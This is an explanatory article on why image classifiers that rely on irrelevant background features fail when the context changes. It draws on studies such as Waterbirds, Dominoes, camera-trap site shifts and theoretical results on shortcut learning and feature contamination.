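# Overfitting in image classifiers: how keeping irrelevant features weakens robustness to a change of context

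## What does it mean for an image classifier to keep too many features?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, usually with a score for how strongly the picture matches that label. Most current ones are neural networks, which learn from labelled example pictures rather than follow rules written by a programmer. A feature is anything in a picture that such a network can detect and represent, such as the shape of a beak, a stretch of water or the texture of gravel.

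*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) uses the example of a classifier that labels photographs of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not dangerous. The person's distance from the rails, the direction they face and what they are doing are relevant features, which bear on the correct label in every setting. The colour of the shed behind them is an irrelevant feature. A classifier that uses all of these features does well on photographs from the yard that supplied its training pictures. But when the same person appears beside a wooded stretch of line, at the same distance and in the same posture, the danger score drops, because part of it came from the yard. The classifier still uses every relevant feature, but its score also depends on an irrelevant one.

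Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the task. Müller and Klausing point out that train drivers infer danger from the surroundings, but they could treat the background as irrelevant in their own study because all their photographs came from one railway testing facility, where the backgrounds differed only in surface details.

If most of the photographs labelled dangerous happened to come from one yard, the yard would be a spurious feature, meaning one that is irrelevant but correlated with the label in the training data. A classifier might then use the yard instead of the person's position. Researchers call this a shortcut. In the railway case above, by contrast, the classifier still uses the relevant features.

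### Training, overfitting and over-training

During training, the network computes a score for every possible label of a picture, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The training procedure then computes a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, equal to −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. The loss falls from about 0.69 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The procedure adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss, then repeats this for the remaining pictures. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch, and training usually takes many epochs.

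An image classifier passes a picture through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the previous layer into new numbers. The numbers that encode the picture before the final decision are its representation. The last layer only multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, note that the loss acts directly on this last step, and that any structure in earlier layers is a by-product.

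Nothing in the loss separates the person from the scenery. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, make the point with a short piece of algebra. In a common type of network, the score for a label is a sum of contributions from all the patches of the picture, so it splits exactly into two parts:

score = (sum over object patches) + (sum over background patches)

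Relevant and irrelevant features enter the score in the same way. If gravel raises the probability of the correct label on the training pictures, giving weight to gravel lowers the loss.

Overfitting means fitting details of the training images that do not hold for new images. Its usual sign is a low error on the training set and a much higher error on images held back from it. The chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning* in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning treats a low training error as usually easy to reach in practice, since some setting of the weights will always fit the training data, and good performance on new data as much harder to achieve.

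Over-training means continuing to train a network after its results on new images have stopped improving. It refers to how long training lasts, whereas overfitting refers to what the network has fitted. A large network can overfit two hundred photographs well before it has trained for too long. It can also train for many epochs past its best point without doing any worse on new images.

Ying (2019), in *An Overview of Overfitting and its Solutions*, attributes overfitting to noise in the data, the limited size of the training set and the complexity of the classifier. One remedy is early stopping, which limits the length of training by ending it before it ceases to help. The others are smaller networks, more data, and regularization, a family of constraints on training that favour the more useful features.

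"New images" can mean more photographs from the same yard or photographs from a different yard. The standard check tests the classifier on a random slice held back from the collection, which covers only the same yard. A classifier can therefore pass it while depending heavily on the shed.

### Holding a feature and using it

A classifier retains a feature if its representation contains that feature, whether or not the decision depends on it. It relies on the feature to the degree that changing the feature changes the decision. A retained feature can turn a right answer into a wrong one only if the classifier relies on it, so whether keeping too many features is harmful depends on how the last layers use them.

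Researchers usually measure what a network retains with a linear probe, a method introduced by Alain and Bengio. The researcher freezes the network, runs pictures through it, records the numbers h at some layer, and trains a separate linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict a property of the pictures from those numbers. For the railway classifier, the property could be which yard a photograph comes from. If the probe predicts the yard well on pictures it has not trained on, that layer holds the information in an easily readable form. The probe does not affect the network, and Alain and Bengio compare it to a thermometer.

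Being able to read a feature from a layer with a probe doesn't prove that training put the feature there. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, the random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

The images used for the probe can also mislead. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain artifact, the mark of a microscope lens, and then probed it with images in which the artifact tended to accompany melanoma. The probe assigned more importance to the artifact as this association grew stronger, up to 12% of the total across all the properties they tested, even though the classifier could not have learned to use it. Their method, which divides the variation in a layer among all the properties at once, put the artifact below 1% in the last two layers.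 The artifact was present in the early layers because it was in the images, and the network filtered it out in later layers.

An accurate probe doesn't show that a network uses the information the probe reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of methods for studying the internals of networks, mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that later steps never access. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts objects. In its final layers, a probe could read the count with more than 90% accuracy from the parts of the representation belonging to the objects. But when Huang and Chang replaced those parts with the corresponding parts from a picture with a different count, the network's answer stayed the same. In the middle layers, the probe recovered the count poorly, yet the same replacement changed the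 answer. Their pictures were plain arrangements of black squares and rectangles, much simpler than photographs, but one counterexample in each direction is enough to show that probe accuracy alone can't establish what a network relies on.

To measure reliance, one has to change something and watch the output. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, remove a visual cue from the picture, leave the rest as intact as possible, and take the difference in the score of the predicted label:

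reliance on the cue = score with the cue − score without it

A background can have a large effect on the classifier's score without changing the label. For example, it might lower the danger score from 0.95 to 0.60, and the answer would still be "dangerous".

Over a whole test set, accuracy can be used in place of the score. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of photographs in nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on the large ImageNet photo collection, correctly labelled 96.2% of the original pictures, 82.3% of those with a background from another picture of the same class, and 76.3% of those with a background from a random class. The six-point difference between the two edited sets measures how much the network relies on the background. Xiao and colleagues compare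 these sets with each other and not with the originals because the larger drop from the originals is partly due to the cutting and pasting. The difference between the edited sets ranged from 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 for networks they trained on a smaller set.

A classifier's reliance on a feature can also change while its representation stays fixed. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retrained only the last layer of ImageNet networks on a mixture of original pictures and pictures with random backgrounds. Accuracy on random backgrounds improved significantly because the last layer gave less weight to background information, which was still as available as before. Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026), in *Representation Is Not Reliance*, also separate the two, finding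 that the visual patterns one network used as shortcuts were still distinguishable inside a network trained without the biased data.

### When the context changes

A context shift is a change in background, place or surroundings between training and use, while the objects and their correct labels stay the same. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), an early measurement that later work keeps citing, opens with an example. A commercial labelling service gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for cattle in an alpine pasture, but for a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" and not "cow".

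Their experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement, so the background at each site stays nearly constant. Out of 20 sites in the American Southwest, they trained a network on pictures from ten, then tested it on pictures from other days at those ten sites and on pictures from nine new sites. The familiar and new sites had the same species in similar proportions. On whole photographs, the error was 19% at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones.

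The most obvious explanation for the higher error at new sites is the background, so Beery and colleagues tested it by cropping each picture to a box around the animal. This greatly reduced the error rate at both kinds of site, to 8% at familiar ones and 20% at new ones, but the rate at new sites was still more than double. Some of the remaining gap may come from lighting and camera angle, which also differ between sites, or from the background left inside the box. Using all the images from each training site instead of a quarter of them only raised accuracy on crops from new sites from 80.6% to 83.4%.

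Beery and colleagues used early stopping. They monitored the network at a separate unfamiliar site during training and saved the version they expected to do best in new places. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar sites still appeared. They do write of "overfitting on the training location backgrounds", but the failure did not require training past the best stopping point.

The effect still appears in newer work. Setpal and Liu report that a ResNet-50 trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds scores 98% when the birds appear in their usual surroundings and 41%, which is below chance, when the surroundings are switched. Their attribution method assigned about 46% of the prediction score to the background. The dataset links bird type very closely to background by design, so it is a harsher test than most real changes of location.

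Raw accuracy after a shift is an awkward way to compare classifiers, because one that is better at everything will also tend to be better in new places. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of a classifier that falls from 80% on familiar images to 75% on shifted ones, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second still has the higher accuracy on shifted images, but it has lost far more. Their solution is to ask what an ordinary classifier with the same familiar accuracy would have scored, and subtract that:

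effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy predicted from familiar images

The prediction comes from a line fitted to the accuracies of many ordinary classifiers on familiar and shifted images. Suppose the line predicts 68% accuracy on shifted images for a classifier that scores 80% on familiar ones, and 79% for a classifier that scores 90%. If the two classifiers actually score 75% and 76% on shifted images, their effective robustness is +7 and −3 points, respectively.

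Effective robustness is only reliable when a line fitted to classifiers' accuracies on familiar images closely predicts their accuracies on new ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a very close fit for many pairs of test sets and a looser one for animals at new camera-trap sites. The fit failed for tumour images from an unfamiliar hospital, where networks with 95% accuracy on familiar images scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on the new ones. The predicted value also depends on which baseline classifiers and which familiar test set are used in the fit, as the background section of *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) explains. A classifier can also gain effective robustness while getting worse on both sets of images, so the raw accuracies should be reported too.

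### The claim about too much training

Müller and Klausing state a common view that overfitting, in which a classifier uses irrelevant features in addition to relevant ones, can occur when models are "trained too extensively" and so develop overly precise representations. On this view, the classifier then stops making correct decisions when the context changes. The claim is background to their study of how people judge explanations of a classifier's decisions. They simulated the classifier and trained no network, so their results are not evidence for or against the claim. They cite Ying for the part about overfitting, but Ying's abstract concerns ordinary unseen test data and does not mention a change of context.

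For the claim to hold, longer training would have to add irrelevant features to the representation, or keep ones that would otherwise fade. Probing the network after each epoch could detect this, within the limits of probes. The classifier's decision would also have to depend more on those features as training went on, which can be tested by swapping backgrounds. Finally, accuracy in new contexts would have to fall by more than any change in accuracy in familiar contexts predicts. A widening accuracy gap between the training photographs and other photographs from the same yard, the usual meaning of overfitting, would not establish any of these conditions.

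## How does using extra features differ from using the wrong ones?

Müller and Klausing distinguish overfitting, where a classifier uses irrelevant features in addition to relevant ones, from shortcut learning, where it uses irrelevant features instead of relevant ones. They name excessive training as a typical cause of overfitting and dataset bias as a typical cause of shortcuts. A collection of pictures is biased if it differs systematically from the world it should represent. If the railway classifier relied on a shortcut, its danger score would hardly change when the person stepped back from the track.

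| | Irrelevant features in addition | Irrelevant features instead |
|---|---|---|
| Usual cause | Too few training images, or too much training | A background that nearly always goes with one label in the training images |
| Usual symptom in a new context | Errors on unclear objects, while clear ones stay correct | Errors wherever the background points to the wrong label |
| Usual remedy | More images, regularization, early stopping | Images in which background and label come apart |

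### A worked example

Suppose a classifier tells waterbirds from landbirds by adding up two kinds of evidence for the correct label:

score = (bird weight × bird evidence) + (background weight × background evidence)

The classifier answers correctly if the score is positive and incorrectly if it is negative. Bird evidence ranges from 0 when the bird is invisible to 1 when it is clear. Background evidence is 1 if the background matches the bird, −1 if it is the wrong background, and 0 if it is plain grey.

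A classifier that uses the background in addition to the bird might give the bird a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 1. It would still classify a clear bird on the wrong background correctly, with a score of 2 − 1 = 1. But it would misclassify a faint bird with evidence 0.4, which scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 on the same background. The faint bird would score 1.8 on a matching background and 0.8 on grey, so the background causes the error.

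In the "instead" case, the bird has weight 0 and the background has weight 2, so every bird on the wrong background scores −2, however clear the bird is. On a grey background the score is 0, and the classifier can only guess.

A classifier that gives the bird a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 2 falls in between, because it uses the bird but relies more on the background. Even a clear bird scores 1 − 2 = −1 on the wrong background, so this classifier also mislabels every bird on the wrong background. On grey, it labels both clear and faint birds correctly, with scores of 1 and 0.4.

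A bird on the wrong background gets the right label only if the bird's evidence is greater than the background weight divided by the bird weight. Evidence never exceeds 1, so accuracy on wrong backgrounds is zero whenever the background weight is at least as large as the bird weight. This accuracy therefore can't distinguish a classifier that ignores birds from one that gives them too little weight, but accuracy on pictures with no background can.

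Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, mention that a network may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. This shows that the network relies on the landscape, but not that it ignores sheep. By the same arithmetic as before, with a weight of 2 for the animal and 1 for the background, a matching background with no animal still scores 0 + 1 = 1.

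Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when location no longer went with shape. They conclude that it had learned a rule based on location. But a network that used both features and gave shape too little weight would also drop to chance, because it would be right whenever the location matched the training arrangement and wrong whenever it didn't.

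### Dataset bias

A classifier can do well in training by using the background instead of the object only if the two go together in the training pictures. The way people collect pictures makes this common. Torralba and Efros (2011) demonstrated it in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* by training a simple linear classifier to tell which of twelve well-known collections an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. When they repeated the test on cars cropped from images in five collections, accuracy was 61%, against 20% for guessing. One collection favoured side views of cars, and another favoured racing cars.

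Torralba and Efros suggest four causes. The first three are that people select particular kinds of scene, photographers tend to frame an object in similar ways, and different people give the same thing different names, such as "grass" and "lawn". The fourth, which they think gets the least attention, is that the pictures without the object cover too little of the rest of the world.

They also trained car classifiers on each of six collections and tested them on all six. They measured average precision, which is 100 if a classifier ranks every picture with a car above every picture without one. The average score was 53.4 on the collection used for training and 27.5 on the other five. Part of such a difference can come from the collections' difficulty. For example, the classifier trained on ImageNet to recognize people scored 20.7 on ImageNet and 33.9 on the others, some of which are much easier.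 We also can't tell from the drop for cars which failure occurred, since a classifier could lose half its score either by ignoring cars or by using street scenery in addition to cars. Dataset bias can therefore lead to either failure, although Müller and Klausing link it to shortcuts.

Larger and more varied collections have not solved the problem. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a modern network on a million images from each of three large web collections. The network identified which collection new images came from with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Even a network with only about 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

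Liu and He's control experiment helps separate dataset bias from memorization. They drew several pretend collections at random from a single real one and trained networks to tell them apart. Because the pretend collections do not really differ, a network can fit the training images only by memorizing which collection each one belongs to, and this became harder as Liu and He added images. When networks had to tell real collections apart instead, adding training images improved their accuracy on new ones. More data from the same sources therefore makes details harder to memorize but a collection's bias easier to learn, so correcting a shortcut requires different pictures rather than simply more of them.

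When image collections with different proportions of each label are combined, the peculiarities of each collection become a spurious feature. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays from several hospitals. It could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the classifier could predict it reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". It did surprisingly badly at new hospitals.

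### Two ways to draw the line

Geirhos and colleagues define overfitting and shortcuts differently from Müller and Klausing, classifying decision rules by the tests they pass. A rule based on overfitting features works on the training images but fails on new images of the same kind. A rule based on shortcut features works on both and fails only when conditions change.

Suppose the shed in the railway yard stands beside a dangerous stretch of track, so it is correlated with danger in both the training photographs and new photographs from the yard. Geirhos and colleagues would call the shed a shortcut feature, because it helps the classifier until the location changes. Müller and Klausing would call a classifier overfitted if it used both the shed and the person's position. The first definition depends on whether a feature is still correlated with the label in new images from the same source,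 and the second depends on whether the classifier also uses the relevant feature.

The standard check on held-back photographs from the same yard can therefore reveal a memorized detail, but not reliance on the shed.

### Birds on the wrong background

The most direct measurements of the two failures come from Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of water or land. In the standard version, 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird on the wrong background. Kirichenko and colleagues, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, made versions in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time, and another with the birds on plain grey. They trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on each version.

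They reported worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the network does worst. They also reversed the task, training networks to name the type of place, with the bird as the irrelevant feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy for both tasks, in percent.

| Training pictures | Naming the bird: full pictures | Naming the bird: grey background | Naming the place: full pictures | Naming the place: no bird |
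|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and place match 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| Match 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 | 77.4 | 93.1 |
| Match 100% of the time | 38.4 | 94.0 | 36.1 | 92.7 |
| Relevant part only | 75.2 | 95.5 | 91.8 | 92.4 |

As the match between bird and background became closer, accuracy on full pictures fell from 91.9% to 38.4%, but accuracy on grey backgrounds stayed at about 94%. A network that used only the background would have had to guess on grey. So even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background could recognize birds well without a misleading background. It also scored 38.4% on full pictures, where a network that used only the background would have scored zero. In the terms of the worked example, the bird outweighed the wrong background in more than a third of the pictures in the worst group.

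When the task was reversed and the networks had to name the place, the bird interfered about as much as the background had before. This suggests that the networks had no special tendency to rely on backgrounds. In both tasks, the interference came from whichever irrelevant part of the image was correlated with the label.

The 50% row is the closest to a pure case of using an extra, irrelevant feature. The background there gives no information about the label, so a network gains nothing by using it in place of the bird. Accuracy was still 2.8 points lower on full pictures than on grey. The network may have given the background some weight, but clutter could also explain the difference, since a bird is harder to make out against branches or waves than against grey. The last row supports the clutter explanation. A network trained only on birds against grey could not have learned during that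 training to associate water with waterbirds, yet its accuracy fell from 95.5% on grey to 75.2% on full pictures.

Comparing full pictures with each other avoids most of this difficulty, because the clutter is the same. Relative to a 50% match, a 95% match lowered worst-group accuracy by about 18 points, and a 100% match lowered it by about 54.

Much of the networks' ability to recognize birds came from ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on the standard Waterbirds pictures from random starting weights, and its worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, compared with 74.9% when training started from ImageNet weights. Training a new last layer for each network on pictures with balanced backgrounds raised these figures to 53.9% and 92.9%. Without ImageNet, then, the network relied almost entirely on the background to classify birds, and its representation held much less usable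 information about the bird.

### Do the two scores really add up?

The worked example assumes that the score is the sum of the evidence from the bird and the evidence from the background. Setpal and Liu's algebra also splits the score into a sum, patch by patch. But the numbers a network computes for a patch also depend on what surrounds it, so the bird's contribution to the score could change when the background does.

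Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by giving a network trained on Waterbirds three versions of each test picture: the whole picture, the bird on grey, and the background without the bird. They found that

score of the whole picture ≈ score of the bird alone + score of the background alone

They conclude that the network processes bird and background almost independently and adds the results together in the last layer. The score of the whole picture also correlated more closely with the score of the bird alone than with the score of the background alone.

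This makes the weighted sum a reasonable model for Waterbirds, where researchers pasted birds onto backgrounds and either kind of bird can appear on either kind of background. It may be a worse model of ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues point out that recognizing an object can depend on a highly nonlinear combination of features. A pair of fixed weights could not describe such a combination.

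### Holding the right feature while using the wrong one

The networks in Kirichenko and colleagues' Dominoes tests start from random weights, so they can't have learned the relevant feature from ImageNet. Each picture stacks one small image on another. The top image is a handwritten 0 or 1, which are easy to tell apart. The bottom image is harder to classify and shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The bottom image determines the label, and the top image matches it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training pictures.

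When the match was 100%, worst-group accuracy was 0% for all three kinds of picture. Judging by their decisions, these networks relied entirely on the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its representation, using pictures in which the top half no longer predicted the label. For the 7s and 9s, the probe reached 99% worst-group accuracy.

A probe can succeed even if the network hasn't learned the relevant feature, so they added a baseline. They trained networks on the top halves alone and then probed them for the bottom halves. These probes reached 92.5% for the 7s and 9s, 92.1% for the clothes and 61.4% for the vehicles. When the match was 100%, the probes of the original networks did about as well as this baseline for the clothes and vehicles, so only the 7s and 9s give clear evidence that a network learned the relevant feature despite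 a perfect shortcut. When the match was 99% or 95%, the probes of the original networks beat the baseline for all three kinds of picture and came close to the accuracy of a network trained on the bottom halves alone.

They ran a similar test on coloured digits. When colour matched the label in 100% of the training images, a new last layer trained on randomly coloured digits raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%, so the representation clearly still contained information about shape. But Alain and Bengio could classify digits even from an untrained network's features, so this result alone doesn't prove that the information came from training.

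Removing the shortcut from a picture is also an imperfect test of whether a network relies on it. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the top half of Dominoes pictures with black, but accuracy could still depend on that half. A handwritten 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network may treat an empty half as a 1. Similarly, a grey background might look more like water than forest.

A classifier can base its decisions on one feature instead of another and still represent both. The network trained on 7s and 9s, for example, used the top digit to classify images but also represented the bottom one.

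### A scale between the two failures

Between the pure cases there is room for every ratio of weights, and Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, propose a measure that runs from 0 to 1. It compares the labels that a classifier gives to pairs of pictures. Applied to birds and backgrounds, it is the average of two failure rates:

- how often two pictures with different types of bird but the same type of background get the same label
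- how often two pictures with the same type of bird but different types of background get different labels

A classifier that uses only the bird scores 0, and one that uses only the background scores 1. The classifier with weights of 2 and 1 mislabels only faint birds on the wrong background, so it scores 0.25 if a quarter of the birds are faint and each type of bird is equally common on both backgrounds.

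The measure depends only on the classifier's answers, so, like accuracy on wrong backgrounds, it can't show whether the classifier has the relevant feature. The classifier with weights of 1 and 2 scores 1, just like the one that ignores birds. Telling them apart still requires a probe or a plain background.

A classifier can also move along this scale as it trains. When Li and colleagues trained a network on coloured digits, it learned colour quickly at first, and digit shape became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the pictures made the colour shortcut stronger, although the noise carried no information about the label.

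The two failures can affect different pictures in the same network. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how an ordinary classifier first uses the background to fit the majority of training pictures, where the background matches the label. Once the network fits these confidently, their loss becomes almost flat. With the cross-entropy loss, the push that a picture gives to the score of its correct label is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that label, so the push is fifty times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. Further training on the majority then does little to make the network learn the object. The network goes on to overfit the few pictures in which the background is wrong, fitting details that do not help with new ones. In the standard Waterbirds set, those few would be the 240 mismatched pictures.

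### A proof that the shortcut comes first

The Waterbirds and Dominoes results suggest that networks usually learn both the relevant feature and the shortcut but weight them badly. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) question this in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They prove that in one simple setting the network hardly learns the relevant feature, and they write that methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts depend on "as yet unjustified assumptions about the learned representations".

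Each example in this setting is a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1. The correct label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as XOR. Neither number alone predicts the label. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise. The network has a single hidden layer, and each training step uses a fresh batch of examples.

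LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ is much smaller than 1/log d, then as d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the third number matches the label and to 0 on examples where it doesn't. This happens even though the network has seen enough examples that it would have learned the XOR rule if the spurious feature had been absent.

The proof divides training into two phases. At first, the network's scores are close to zero. The weights for the relevant and spurious features grow by a similar proportion at each step, but the spurious feature also gets a fixed boost that is larger by a factor of about √d, because it predicts the label directly. The network soon relies almost completely on the spurious feature. In the second phase, it is already confident about most examples, so their loss produces only small updates. The updates to the relevant feature shrink exponentially as this confidence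 grows, and its weights stay close to their small starting values. The network therefore uses the spurious feature instead of the relevant one in a stricter sense than in the Dominoes test with 7s and 9s, since training hardly develops the relevant feature even inside the network.

The result changes when the correlation is weaker. In simulations with d = 100 and a larger, fixed λ, the spurious weights grew and then shrank, and several neurons learned the XOR rule after about 500 steps. The network separated into neurons for the relevant feature and neurons for the spurious one, though the spurious feature never disappeared completely. LaBonte and Muthukumar say that this separation justifies the assumption behind Kirichenko and colleagues' method, which retrains the last layer to give the relevant feature more weight. Given their theorem, however, the assumption is justified only when the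 correlation is not too close to perfect.

They also analyse a simplified version with a single neuron, in which the relevant feature grows at the rate

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

once the spurious feature has settled. This gives about 0.28 when the spurious feature matches the label 95% of the time, 0.09 at 99% and 0.014 at 99.9%. The relevant feature would thus take roughly three times as long to catch up at 99% as at 95%, and about twenty times as long at 99.9%. The Dominoes results show a similar pattern, with the relevant feature easy to read at 95% and 99% but often no better than the baseline at 100%.

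The theorem covers a much simpler case than photograph classification, a two-layer network with one relevant feature, one spurious feature and small random starting weights. A network that starts from ImageNet weights already has features for recognizing birds, which may be why the Waterbirds networks still recognized birds so well after training with a 100% match.

The proof is also relevant to the causes in Müller and Klausing's distinction. Because the network gets fresh examples at every step, its shortcut can't come from memorizing a limited training set. It doesn't come from training for too long either. The shortcut takes over early, and in the simulations with a weaker correlation, the network learned the relevant feature only because training continued.

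## Why do networks learn features that do not predict the label?

A network learns a background that usually goes with the label because using it lowers the loss, but a background that appears equally often with every label does not help in this way. Yet when Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on birds whose background matched them only half the time, it did slightly worse on full pictures than on birds against plain grey. Background clutter may fully explain this, but the network may also have learned the background as a feature. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Contamination* that a network can learn irrelevant features along with the relevant ones even when the irrelevant ones have no correlation with the label.

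The setting is designed to rule out the usual explanations. The background is uncorrelated with the label, so it can't act as a spurious feature. The relevant features determine the label perfectly, so no other features are needed to predict it. Background and relevant features occupy separate directions in the input, so the network can't learn one merely because it overlaps with the other.

### A background with no information

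Each example in this setting has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each feature j has a strength z_j, a random number between 0 and 1 that is independent of the label and of the other features. The input is

x = y × (sum of z_j m_j over relevant features) + (sum of z_j m_j over background features)

where m_j is the direction that stands for feature j. A relevant feature is therefore positive in one class and negative in the other, while a background feature is positive in both. In the railway example, the person's position changes with the label, but the gravel of the yard is in every photograph, dangerous or not.

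In the new context, the relevant features behave as before and the background strengths lie between −1 and 0. A classifier that ignored the background would do equally well in both contexts.

The network has one hidden layer of m neurons. Each neuron multiplies the input by its weights, adds up the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive and 0 if it is not. This rule is called ReLU, and a neuron "fires" when its sum is positive. The network's score is

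h(x) = sum over neurons of a_k × ReLU(w_k · x)

where w_k holds the weights of neuron k and a_k is either +1/m or −1/m. Training changes w_k but not a_k, so each neuron can only ever raise the score of one class. The loss is the hinge loss, max(1 − y h(x), 0), which reaches zero once the score has the correct sign and a size of at least 1. Training also includes weight decay, a common form of regularization that keeps shrinking the weights.

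### How the background gets into a neuron

A training example x changes the weights of a neuron that raises the score of class +1 only if the neuron fires on x and the loss on x is not yet zero. The training step then adds a small multiple of x to the neuron's weights if x belongs to class +1, and subtracts it if x belongs to class −1.

These changes all raise the weight of a relevant feature, because the feature is positive in class +1, where the step adds it, and negative in class −1, where the step subtracts it. A background feature is positive in both classes, so examples from class +1 raise its weight and examples from class −1 lower it. If the neuron fires equally often for both classes, the changes cancel and the background weight stays at its initial value.

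As training proceeds, neurons stop firing equally often for both classes. The random starting weights make a neuron respond slightly more to one class, and as its weights on the relevant features grow, its weighted sum of inputs rises on that class and falls on the other. Zhang and colleagues prove that after enough training steps, a fixed share of the neurons fire almost always for their own class and almost never for the other. They call this activation asymmetry.

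The key formula gives the average change in a neuron's weight on background feature j at each step, up to a constant:

change ∝ average of [(+1 for the neuron's own class, −1 for the other) × (1 if the neuron fires, 0 if not) × z_j]

Suppose the background feature z_j averages 0.5 and has little effect on whether the neuron fires. If the neuron fires on half the examples of each class, its own class contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the other class contributes −0.125, for a total of 0. If it fires on 95% of its own class and 5% of the other, the contributions are 0.2375 and −0.0125, for a total of 0.225. A relevant feature contributes positively for both classes, so its total is 0.25 in either case. Once the neuron has specialized, the background feature's weight therefore grows almost as fast as a relevant feature's.

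Zhang and colleagues prove that, after a certain number of steps, this growth gives the specialized neurons a substantial combined weight on the relevant features and, up to logarithmic factors, on the background features too. The neurons for class −1 go through the same process with the classes exchanged, so the background ends up with positive weight in the neurons of both classes.

The formula works because background strengths are positive on average. If a background feature were negative as often as positive, its contributions would average about zero as long as the neuron gave it no weight, so the neuron would learn little of it. The neuron learns the typical background of the training pictures, which is present whatever the label.

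A linear network avoids the problem because its neurons pass on negative sums as well as positive ones. Every example therefore acts on every neuron, and the middle factor in the formula is always 1. The two classes then contribute 0.25 and −0.25, so the total stays at zero even if a neuron responds much more strongly to one class. Zhang and colleagues prove that the background weights in a linear network remain about as small as the random starting weights. But a linear network can learn only labels that a weighted sum of the inputs can separate, which is far too restrictive for photographs.

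### One neuron in a new context

A small example shows what happens when the background changes. Suppose a neuron has learned three relevant features and one background feature, all with weight w, and each has a typical value of 0.5 in images of the neuron's class. The neuron's output is then:

- 3 × 0.5w + 0.5w = 2w for a familiar image
- 3 × 0.5w − 0.5w = w when the background flips to −0.5
- 0 when the relevant features are faint, at 0.3, and the background is −1, because the sum is 0.9w − w = −0.1w

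In the last case, the neuron outputs zero. The relevant features are still in the image, and the neuron still has the right weights for them, but none of that evidence reaches the score. This happens because the neuron adds the contributions of relevant and irrelevant features together before applying ReLU, so the irrelevant ones can make the sum negative.

In their main result on new contexts, Zhang and colleagues prove that as the number of features grows, the trained network's loss tends to zero on new examples from the familiar context but stays at a constant size, up to logarithmic factors, in the new context. This shows that the scores get weaker in the new context, but not how many labels are wrong, because the hinge loss can be large even when the answer is right. For example, a correct answer with a score of 0.5 has a loss of 0.5.

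In the example, a matching neuron for the other class would have weight −w on the relevant features and w on the background. Its sum is −1.5w + 0.5w = −w on the familiar image and −2w after the flip, so it outputs zero both times. The flipped background therefore reduces support for the right label without adding any for the wrong one, whereas with a shortcut, the wrong background adds support for the wrong label. If both neurons output zero, the score is zero and the classifier has no basis for choosing a label. In a larger network, the contributions of the remaining neurons would determine the label.

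The theorem also assumes an extreme shift, in which all the background features turn negative together. A real change of place more often just removes the usual background. With the background at 0, the neuron's output on a clear image falls only from 2w to 1.5w, and the faint image still produces 0.9w, so a missing background alone can't stop this neuron from firing. It could stop a neuron with a threshold, which many real neurons have. If the sum had to exceed w before the neuron fired, the faint image would activate it with the familiar background, at 1.4w, but not without it.

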